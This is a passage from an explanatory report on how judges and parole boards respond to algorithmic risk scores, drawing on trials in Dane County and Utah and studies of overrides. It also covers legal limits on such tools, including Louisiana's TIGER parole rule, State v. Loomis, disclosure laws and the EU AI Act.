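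People can be anchored by a machine's prediction without copying it. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked members of the public to predict whether real defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend, and gave some of them the machine's prediction. The advice had only a small effect, mostly shifting participants towards predicting that defendants would not reoffend. Participants followed it more often only when the researchers paid them to do so. Paying for correct answers had no such effect, nor did telling participants after each case what the defendant had done. The participants had no careers or reputations at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of blame.

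### Who gets the blame

In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) points out that a judge's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a high-risk score in the file makes the judge look worse. If the file contains a recommendation to release, the judge can share the blame with whoever wrote it.

A change in Kentucky's law let Albright test this. Judges there already saw whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same, so a judge who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about any defendant.

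Before the law took effect, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones before and after the law, and found that the law increased lenient decisions by 50%, which would raise the share to almost half.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored them. To estimate how often judges had ignored the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges had apparently used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage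 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges had little need of an algorithm to see that these people were low risk.

This is good evidence that a recommendation affects judges separately from the prediction behind it. The evidence that blame is the reason is weaker. Judges may also have changed their decisions because the legislature had told them what it wanted.

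In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the 2011 law changed bail-setting considerably but only slightly increased releases before trial. Judges gradually returned to their earlier practices, and missed court dates and new crimes both rose somewhat.

Elections provide a more direct test of whether judges use scores to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they went back to their usual practice. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so some defendants were probably detained because of the date of their hearing, with little benefit to the public. This is the strongest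 evidence that judges use scores to protect themselves.

### Counting a fact twice, or not at all

Suppose a defendant's risk would be 20% without a pending charge and is 30% with one. The tool reports 30%. The judge then notices the pending charge in the file and adds another ten points, reaching 40%. If the judge detains anyone above 35%, this defendant goes to jail because the pending charge counted twice.

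The data from Angelova and colleagues fit this pattern. Among people the tool recommended releasing, those whom judges detained anyway had more previous arrests and convictions and were more often on probation or parole. The tool's score already reflected these facts. But this doesn't prove double counting, because each score covers a range of points, and a person with a long record may be riskier than others with the same score. Judges who predicted well also treated these facts in much the same way as judges who predicted badly, so double counting probably doesn't explain why some predicted better.

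Judges can also offset a factor that the tool counts. Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing to help them divert low-risk people from prison. Young people get higher scores because they reoffend more, but judges often see youth as a reason for mercy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations, which suggests that they had other aims. There was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. If judges had followed every recommendation, the largest change in who went to prison would have been a relative increase in imprisonment for defendants under 23.

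Not all of these departures are errors. Sentencing judges may lawfully consider whether a 19-year-old deserves less punishment, and a risk score doesn't measure that. But a legislature that expects savings from a tool should first check whether judges are willing to act on the facts that drive its predictions.

### The same score for different people

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen ran an online experiment in which members of the public predicted how real defendants would behave before trial, some with the help of a risk score. They found signs that the score influenced predictions differently by race, pushing estimates of risk upwards about a quarter more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging its accuracy or their own.

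Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a hypothetical case to sentence. Adding risk information made judges less likely to imprison a relatively well-off defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one.

The results from real courts are mixed. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation against money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. But Stevenson found that Kentucky's law had no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for differences between regions. In Virginia, racial gaps in sentencing did not change statewide, but in the courts that seemed to use the tool most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that New York City judges do not follow their tool's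 release recommendations and are not consistent across races. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no change in racial fairness.

Judges' unequal use of scores is therefore a real risk, but not inevitable. A court can check for it by comparing how often judges override the same recommendation for defendants of different races, which testing the tool alone would not reveal.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

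McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him.

Judges learn much more from releases that go wrong than from unnecessary detention. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while free before trial. The judges who were worse at predicting misconduct became much more likely to detain low-risk people, even though one such case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The misconduct rate among the people they released did not detectably change.

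The same gap in feedback could hide a tool's mistakes. If judges detained everyone with a score of 6, the court could never discover that many of them were safe to release. The judges in this city disagreed with the tool often enough to avoid that, releasing more than half of the people it recommended detaining. Those people's misconduct rate was 14.8 percentage points higher than that of released people whom the tool had recommended releasing, so the score did contain useful information.

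### The Dane County trial

The best way to find out how a score affects judges is to show it to them in some cases, chosen at random, and withhold it in others. Dane County did this with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout contained the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's release matrix. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

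The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go home without paying anything. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge was not shown the PSA, and in about 76% when the judge was. The figure would have been close to 100% if the judge had been following the PSA automatically.

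The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, with or without the PSA. Showing the judge the PSA changed who had to pay for release, but the total barely changed because increases in some cases offset decreases in others. It raised the use of cash bail from 43% to 52% of cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where the PSA recommended a signature bond.

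Random assignment let the researchers test whether these were better choices despite the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 700 in each would behave well on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gives a signature bond to 600 of those 700, so 100 get bail unnecessarily. With the score, the judge gives one to 620, so 80 get bail unnecessarily. The difference of 20 would be the same if the total were 750 in both groups, and random assignment makes the totals about equal. The researchers can therefore measure the change in mistakes without knowing how many mistakes there were.

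They found no significant change, whether they counted missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The PSA did not help the judge tell who needed cash bail.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the PSA. No defendants went through such a system, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, following the PSA would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. On violent arrests, the judge did better than the PSA if the county considered releasing someone who is then arrested for violence up to nearly three times as bad as setting bail unnecessarily. Above that, they could not tell from the data which was better.

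Imai and colleagues had looked at the same early cases for differences by sex and race. The share of women who got cash bail was 21% without the PSA and 16% with it, while for men it was 26% and 28%. These differences are small enough to have arisen by chance. The team called the evidence on sex suggestive and found that the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) published the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, confirming that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrest, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But police rearrested 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days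 in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates was surprisingly similar across scores. Cash bail also seemed to make little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If the PSA changed the bail decision for 10 in every 100 defendants, and 5% of them responded to bail, it would have changed the behaviour of about one defendant in 200. Even a much more accurate score could achieve little if bail has so little effect on behaviour.

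The trial may have understated how much a score would influence judges in everyday use. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the early data came from a single judge who saw the PSA in only half the cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might pay less attention to a score that is often missing. The judge might also have learned which facts count most in the PSA and applied them in the other half. Either habit would make decisions with and without the score more alike. Raji and Liu used the trial's data to simulate different designs and found that the choice of design could change the estimated effect. A trial that gave some judges the score in every case and others in none would avoid much of this problem, but it would need many more judges.

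### The Utah trial

A second trial, in four Utah counties, tested the PSA with much stricter judges. Imai and colleagues reported results from 9,855 first arrests in their 2026 paper on triage scores. The judges decided from paperwork alone. The trial randomised by defendant, so the judge saw the PSA for either all of a person's arrests or none of them.

The table compares the two trials. Each figure is a percentage of all cases in that column, and "released" means the judge did not require cash bail.

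| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, judge released | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge released | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge set cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
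| Judge agreed with PSA | 69.9 | 75.5 | 42.3 | 48.3 |

The Utah figures of 52.7% and 46.1% are shares of all cases, not just those in which the PSA recommended release. The PSA recommended release in about two-thirds of cases, and in those, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time when they did not see the recommendation and about 72% when they did.

Showing judges the PSA raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places, but the effect on defendants differed because the judges started from different positions. In Dane County, the share of people who got cash bail stayed the same. In Utah, the share released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%, and nearly all of the increase came from cases in which the PSA recommended release. To predict whether the tool will make a court harsher or more lenient, a county therefore also needs to know what its judges do now and what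 its local matrix recommends.

The Utah pattern fits the idea that a recommendation shields judges from blame for being lenient. Judges might equally have learned from the prediction that some defendants were safer than they had thought. The trial can't separate these explanations because judges received the prediction and the recommendation together.

The extra leniency seems to have led to few additional arrests. The paper's rearrest rates for each combination of decision and recommendation imply that police rearrested about 16% of all defendants within two years in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it. The gap is less than one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a small increase is possible. But there was no clear rise in arrests, even though Utah released about five more people in every hundred without cash bail.

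In Imai and colleagues' analysis, whether judges make better decisions with the PSA depends on how bad a court considers cash bail, a new arrest and the regret of having set bail for someone who didn't need it. In general, the more weight a court gives to the harm of cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. For some combinations of values, the data are inconclusive.

### What overrides add

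Both trials measured the effect of showing judges a score, while Angelova and colleagues studied what judges add when they overrule one. They used 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, the facts they were based on, a recommendation, and details that the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address and any sign of mental illness. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

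A judge might override the tool just because they prefer to release more people, which wouldn't show that they predict poorly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. To estimate how the people a judge detained would have behaved, they used the records of other judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

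On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so a focus on the most serious outcome doesn't explain the judges' performance.

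This seems to contradict the Dane County result, where the judge did better than the PSA. The tools may explain part of the difference, since the mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times. The studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's actual recommendations, including cut-offs that called for a lot of cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still give bad advice if officials set the cut-offs too low.

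The successful judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford. The less successful judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address, and set money bail more often.

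It would be hard to restrict overrides to the judges who beat the tool. The researchers can estimate what share of judges do so, but most of the figures for individual judges are too imprecise to show which ones. Identifying them would be even harder in a court with fewer cases. There is also a good reason to let every judge correct a plain mistake in the record, even if most of their other overrides do harm.

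### Judges who ignore the score

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed Pennsylvania judges about a new sentencing tool and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it, which challenges the assumption that judges rely on predictive tools uncritically. The most common reason, according to her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was that they found it unhelpful. Judges had so little use for the tool partly because activists, lawyers and academics had spent years pressing the state's sentencing commission to weaken it. The interviews help explain why a court can adopt a tool and see no effect, but they can't show how many decisions a tool changed, and judges may not notice or admit its influence.

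Other judges use scores to support decisions they have already made. *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* (Feiner, 2024) describes research at Northwestern University that found this pattern. A judge can cite a high score when inclined to detain someone and dismiss one when inclined to release. The written record may then make the tool look much more influential than it was.

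Lawyers can be just as reluctant. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had said they were keen to have it, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the team could not measure its effect on sentencing. In interviews, some said they distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. Others had ethical concerns about its design, and many did not want to change how they worked. Defenders may find it easier than judges to ignore a prediction, because they face much less public criticism for doing so than a judge does for releasing a high-risk defendant.

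The evidence best supports the view that judges use these tools selectively. Scores and recommendations do influence judges, but in the two trials they raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Judges seem most willing to follow advice that suits their aims or protects them from criticism, and they ignore much of the rest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Neglect is well documented in some places, such as Pennsylvania. Wholesale over-reliance has little support so far, though most of the evidence comes from American courts that used simple tools and left judges free to reject the advice.

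### What presentation and training can change

The choice with the best evidence is whether to give judges a recommendation as well as a risk level. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation changed many decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. A county that prints "release without money bail" next to a score is therefore making policy, and should choose those words as carefully as it would any other bail rule. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) urged policy makers to take great care with these tools, and pointed to research showing that the tools' effects depend on how judges use them.

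A court could also show the score only where it is likely to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated when showing it would have been worthwhile in Dane County, using new arrests as the outcome. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants who had fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, plus a flag for violence. This would have lowered the rate of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point, which is a weak reason to redesign the system. Raji and Liu suggest another reason for restraint. Judges may stop responding if they see too many high-risk labels, though the study modelled this possibility and did not observe it in judges.

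Explanations have been less useful than their supporters hoped. Yacoby and colleagues showed eight sitting judges PSA reports that explained how the scores would change if one fact about the defendant were different, for example if the defendant had not missed a previous court date. Some judges at first thought the defendant's record had really changed. Once they understood that the change was hypothetical, they ignored it, because they had to decide about the actual defendant. The sample is small, but the objection is sensible. A list of the facts that the score already includes would probably be more useful, since it could help judges avoid counting those facts again.

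The mid-Atlantic city had trained all its judges on the scoring system, and most of their overrides still made predictions worse, so training in how the score works is not enough. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. This might work, because the successful judges gave more weight to such facts, but it may not if those judges were also better at interpreting them. A court could test this by randomly choosing which judges get the training first, then comparing their overrides with those of judges still waiting for it.

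## Setting the legal limits: weight, disclosure, challenge and review

Judges in the Dane County and Utah trials could reject the score, and often did, but a legislature can take that freedom away. Any jurisdiction that adopts a tool therefore needs rules on how much weight the score carries, what the agency must disclose about it, how a defendant or prisoner can challenge it, and who reviews the tool once it is in use.

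### How a treatment tool became a bar to parole

About a decade ago, Louisiana's prison department and researchers at Louisiana State University used a $1.75 million federal grant to build a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica and Verite News investigated the tool in 2025. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people at highest risk. From 2018, the parole board also considered the scores, but could weigh them against everything else it knew.

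A Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2024 made parole conditional on a low-risk rating from a "validated" tool that the head of the prison department has approved. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) also lists other conditions, including three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, and a unanimous vote of the board. Good conduct is therefore necessary, but it can't make up for a moderate score. Another law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024.

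Most of TIGER's inputs are facts about the past, such as the prisoner's crimes, age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. None of them covers what the prisoner has done in custody to change. The department told reporters that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. The digest does not name TIGER or define "low risk". Whoever sets the tool's cut-off therefore decides who can get a hearing, and could open or close parole to thousands of people without a legislative vote.

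Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate risk rating had made him ineligible for parole. Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, had persuaded the board to release him in 2021. At Allen's hearing, one board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him. Nearly four years later, Allen was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

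Reporters chose these two cases, so Allen's success is weak evidence of how most people with moderate scores would behave. But even if 40 of every 100 people with such a score reoffended, 60 would not, and a hearing gives the board a chance to try to identify them. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out large parts of its prison population automatically.

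### Louisiana's reasons and the results so far

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. The board's figures don't support this well, because the number of cases it heard had already fallen 40% between 2016 and 2023. Governor Jeff Landry called early release an insult to crime victims. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the changes as a deliberate choice by lawmakers to reserve parole for people who can show rehabilitation, good conduct and a low risk of reoffending.

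A legislature is entitled to want fewer people released, and a fixed rule at least treats people with the same score alike. The claim that the rule improves safety is weaker. According to the annual report, about 23% of the people whom the board released returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. The board picks safer people, so this gap doesn't prove that parole prevents crime. The people tracked for those five years also left prison well before the 2024 law took away the board's power to release someone with a moderate score, so the figure is better evidence for the old system than for the new one.

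Some prisoners with moderate scores who can't get a hearing still leave early because "good time" rules make their release mandatory. In the 2025 fiscal year, the board began reviewing these cases to see whether particular supervision conditions might help.

Parole has become rarer. In the two years before Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people, according to a later ProPublica analysis. In his first two years, it held 714 and released 185. At the old approval rate of 48%, the board would have released about 343 people after those 714 hearings. Fewer hearings therefore account for about 515 of the drop of 673 releases, and a lower approval rate accounts for the rest.

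TIGER's share of that fall is unknown. The law didn't apply for the first seven months of the period, and it also lengthened the time prisoners must keep a clean disciplinary record. Hearings were already declining, partly because a 2017 law had temporarily enlarged the pool of eligible people. The most direct measure is the number of hearings the board cancelled because of risk scores, which was at least 70 between August and mid-December 2024. That count excludes people whose hearings were never scheduled.

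In 2025, lawmakers set the score aside for one group by creating a special panel to parole immigrants without legal status for deportation. ProPublica reported that the panel released nine men that August without applying the low-risk rule. The board's director, Francis Abbott, called this fundamentally different from releasing someone ready for supervision in the community. The distinction is fair if the men stay abroad, but a local prosecutor feared that some would soon return.

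The bar remains for everyone else. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) still lists a low-risk rating among the conditions for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review of that year's legislative session by a group that helps released prisoners, describes small improvements and no broad change of direction.

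No court appears to have ruled on the TIGER requirement. The most likely challenge would rely on the constitutional ban on ex post facto laws, which stops a state from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. In *Warden v. Marrero* (1974), the US Supreme Court remarked that taking parole eligibility away from people already in prison would raise a serious question under this ban. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Court asked whether a change in parole rules created a significant risk of longer imprisonment.

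The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana has ruled both ways on related changes. Texas began requiring a two-thirds vote of the whole parole board to release a man who had needed only a majority of a panel when he committed his crime. Clarke reports in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* that the court held this might violate the ex post facto ban. But in *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*, Clarke reports that in 2013 the court upheld Louisiana rules that let the pardons board refuse a hearing to prisoners seeking shorter sentences. The TIGER rule looks closer to the Texas change, and perhaps more severe, because a prisoner with a moderate score can't get parole however the board would have voted. The state could reply that prisoners never had a right to parole.

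Other legislatures have limited the weight of a score instead. Illinois forbids judges to use a risk assessment as the sole basis for denying pretrial release, but a judge can nearly always satisfy this rule by also citing the charge. A firmer rule would let scores count only in favor of release, so that a low score could speed it up while a higher one led to a full hearing. This rule would suit predictions of rare events such as violence, for which a low-risk label is much more reliable than a high-risk one.

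### *State v. Loomis*: a secret formula with a warning attached

The best-known American ruling on these tools came from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge mentioned this rating, along with other reasons, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

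Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The score described a group, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. The tool also considered sex.

The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the other items. He had also seen the same report as the judge, unlike the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), whose death sentence was based partly on a confidential section of a pre-sentence report. On the second argument, the court said that a judge may consider a score as one factor among several. On the third, it found that using sex made the tool more accurate, which fits the evidence that a single scale overstates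 women's risk.

The court restricted what judges may do with a score. They can't use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. They must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. In practice, the permitted use is hard to separate from the forbidden one, because a defendant whom a judge considers too risky to supervise in the community usually goes to prison. Loomis lost his appeal because the trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

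The ruling also requires every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company has refused, on grounds of trade secrecy, to reveal how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
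- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that these warnings would do little to make judges properly sceptical, because they don't indicate how serious each problem is. Suppose a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10. The judge can't tell from the third warning whether to read that score as 5, 7 or 8. Working that out requires both the formula and the outcome data, and according to the first warning, the formula is unavailable. The warnings are also easy to skip because they are identical in every report.

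The court's reasoning on accuracy has a similar gap, because Loomis's score could have been wrong even if every answer on his questionnaire was correct. The company might have weighted an item badly, or its software might have added up the points incorrectly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked. Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief that might have helped. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

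Rudin and colleagues' later reconstruction of COMPAS shows how little outsiders can establish without disclosure. But equivant's employees replied that every agency using COMPAS already had access to its scoring process. If so, Wisconsin could have asked for defendants to have that access too when it signed the contract.

### What a defence lawyer needs

A lawyer who thinks an input is wrong needs the completed form, the source of each answer and enough time to check them. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that showing a man on probation only a summary page of his LSI-R assessment denied him a fair chance to dispute it. Challenges to inputs are the easiest to win, and correcting a single item, such as a pending charge that the prosecutor has already dropped, can immediately lower a PSA score.

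To contest how a tool weights a factor, a lawyer needs the formula, the cut-offs and usually an expert. The lawyer might argue that the PSA gives too much weight to a charge not yet tested in court, or that a defendant one point above a cut-off differs very little from one just below it. A judge at a bail hearing can't redesign the tool, but can rely less on a score that would change with a small, reasonable adjustment to the weights or cut-offs.

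Idaho has gone furthest in opening pretrial tools to this kind of scrutiny. A 2019 statute opens the data and records behind a tool to public inspection and lets defendants see all the calculations behind their own scores. It also bars builders and users from invoking trade secrecy to withhold this material in a criminal case. A California law passed the same year requires pretrial agencies to publish the items, scoring and weights of their tools, and to validate each tool at least every three years. Idaho's statute is more useful to defendants in court, but California's required validations produce evidence even when no defendant can afford an expert.

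Companies object that competitors could copy a published formula. Wexler (2018), in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, replied that courts can already protect such information by ordering the lawyers and experts who see it not to use it for anything else. A New Jersey appeals court took this approach in *State v. Pickett* (2021) when it gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of software that had analysed DNA evidence. The PSA also shows that a tool can be widely used when its scoring rules are public.

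A defendant can challenge a tool's validation by arguing that it hasn't been shown to work for people like them. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving life sentences, objected to five psychological and risk assessment tools that the federal prison service used on him. He argued that nobody had shown they were valid for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the service had known of this concern for years but hadn't done the research to resolve it. The Court held that the service had therefore broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep information about prisoners accurate.

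The Wisconsin and Canadian courts faced a similar lack of evidence. The Wisconsin court required a warning that nobody had tested COMPAS locally, while the Canadian court ruled that the prison service had a legal duty to find out whether its tools worked. The Canadian approach is much better for defendants, because a person in prison can't run a validation study.

Ewert's victory was limited. The court rejected his constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. It did not order the service to stop using the tools, but said the service might have to, depending on what the research found. His victory also rested on a statute about prison records, so a defendant in a place without such a law would need another basis for the same argument.

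### Michigan's 30%

Michigan's prison department announced that it would begin testing a new prisoner classification system at selected men's facilities on 1 December 2026. The non-profit Recidiviz helped develop the system. The state's four security levels affect how freely prisoners can move and whether they can take part in some training and education. Officials expect the system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement doesn't explain how they calculated that figure.

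Without the calculation, "30% more accurate" could mean very different things. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 prisoners commit a violent act within a year, and the old system flags 200 people.

| | Old system | 30% more violent prisoners flagged | 30% fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners flagged | 200 | 200 | 137 |
| Violent prisoners flagged | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| Violent prisoners missed | 30 | 24 | 30 |
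| Others wrongly flagged | 180 | 174 | 117 |
| Total mistakes | 210 | 198 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 13% | 15% |

On the first reading, the new system finds six more violent prisoners. On the second, it finds no additional violent prisoners but wrongly flags 63 fewer people. Overall accuracy could not have risen by 30% in this example, because the old system was already right about 79% of prisoners.

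A prisoner's security level also affects whether they attack anyone. Prisoners under close watch have fewer chances to do so, so a year without an assault doesn't show that a high rating was wrong. This is a version of the selective labels problem, which the department could partly avoid by introducing the new system at randomly chosen prisons first and comparing the number of assaults there with the number at prisons still using the old system.

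Michigan sensibly plans to see how the pilot performs before deciding whether to extend it. But the announcement doesn't specify what information goes into the ratings, whether staff can override them or how the department will check for bias. It also doesn't describe the tool as AI, although Recidiviz uses that term for its wider platform.

### What an audit should publish, and when to withdraw a tool

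An audit should publish enough for an outsider to redo its calculations. It should give the dates and number of people studied, exactly what counted as a failure, and how many people at each score failed, with separate figures and margins of error for men, women and the main racial groups. It should also compare the new method's results with the old one's on the same people. Because a well-calibrated score can still lead to bad decisions, the audit should report how often staff departed from the tool's advice and what happened afterwards. It can omit names, and may need to merge small groups so that nobody can identify a prisoner.

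The agency should decide before the audit what result would make it stop using the tool. Suppose a parole tool gives people at one risk level a 30% chance of rearrest, but police rearrest only 80 of the 400 people released at that level, or 20%. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the agency can correct the printed figure within weeks, it may not need to abandon the tool. If the score determines parole eligibility, as in Louisiana, the agency should suspend that use until it has fixed the problem.

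In the United States, the First Step Act already requires the Justice Department to validate PATTERN, the federal prison tool, every year and to publish the results. A 2021 review found that PATTERN overpredicted reoffending among many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, and the department later revised the tool.

Withdrawing or correcting a tool helps only people whose cases come later. A prisoner who lost a parole hearing because of a faulty score needs a new hearing, so the agency must record which version of the tool it used for each person.

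### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers weight, disclosure and review. Article 5 bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely" on personality traits or on profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025, doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already relies on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

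The EU AI Act allows tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely on the basis of the profiling" of a person, but Annex III lists them as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. The Act's definition of law enforcement, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes carrying out criminal penalties, so the category can cover prisons and probation services as well as police.

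The boundary between banned and high-risk tools isn't obvious. A score calculated from a prisoner's file is itself profiling, so a tool's classification depends largely on what else goes into the assessment. A European version of the TIGER rule would be open to legal challenge because no human assessment follows a moderate score. The prison service might answer that past convictions are objective facts and that the ban concerns people whom the police suspect on weak evidence. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this question.

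Developers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, check their training data for errors and bias, document how the systems work, state how accurate they are and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be aware of automation bias and able to disregard the output. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using such a system, and people it affects can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision. But the public can see less than it could in Idaho, because the Act puts law enforcement systems in a section of the EU register that only the authorities can see.

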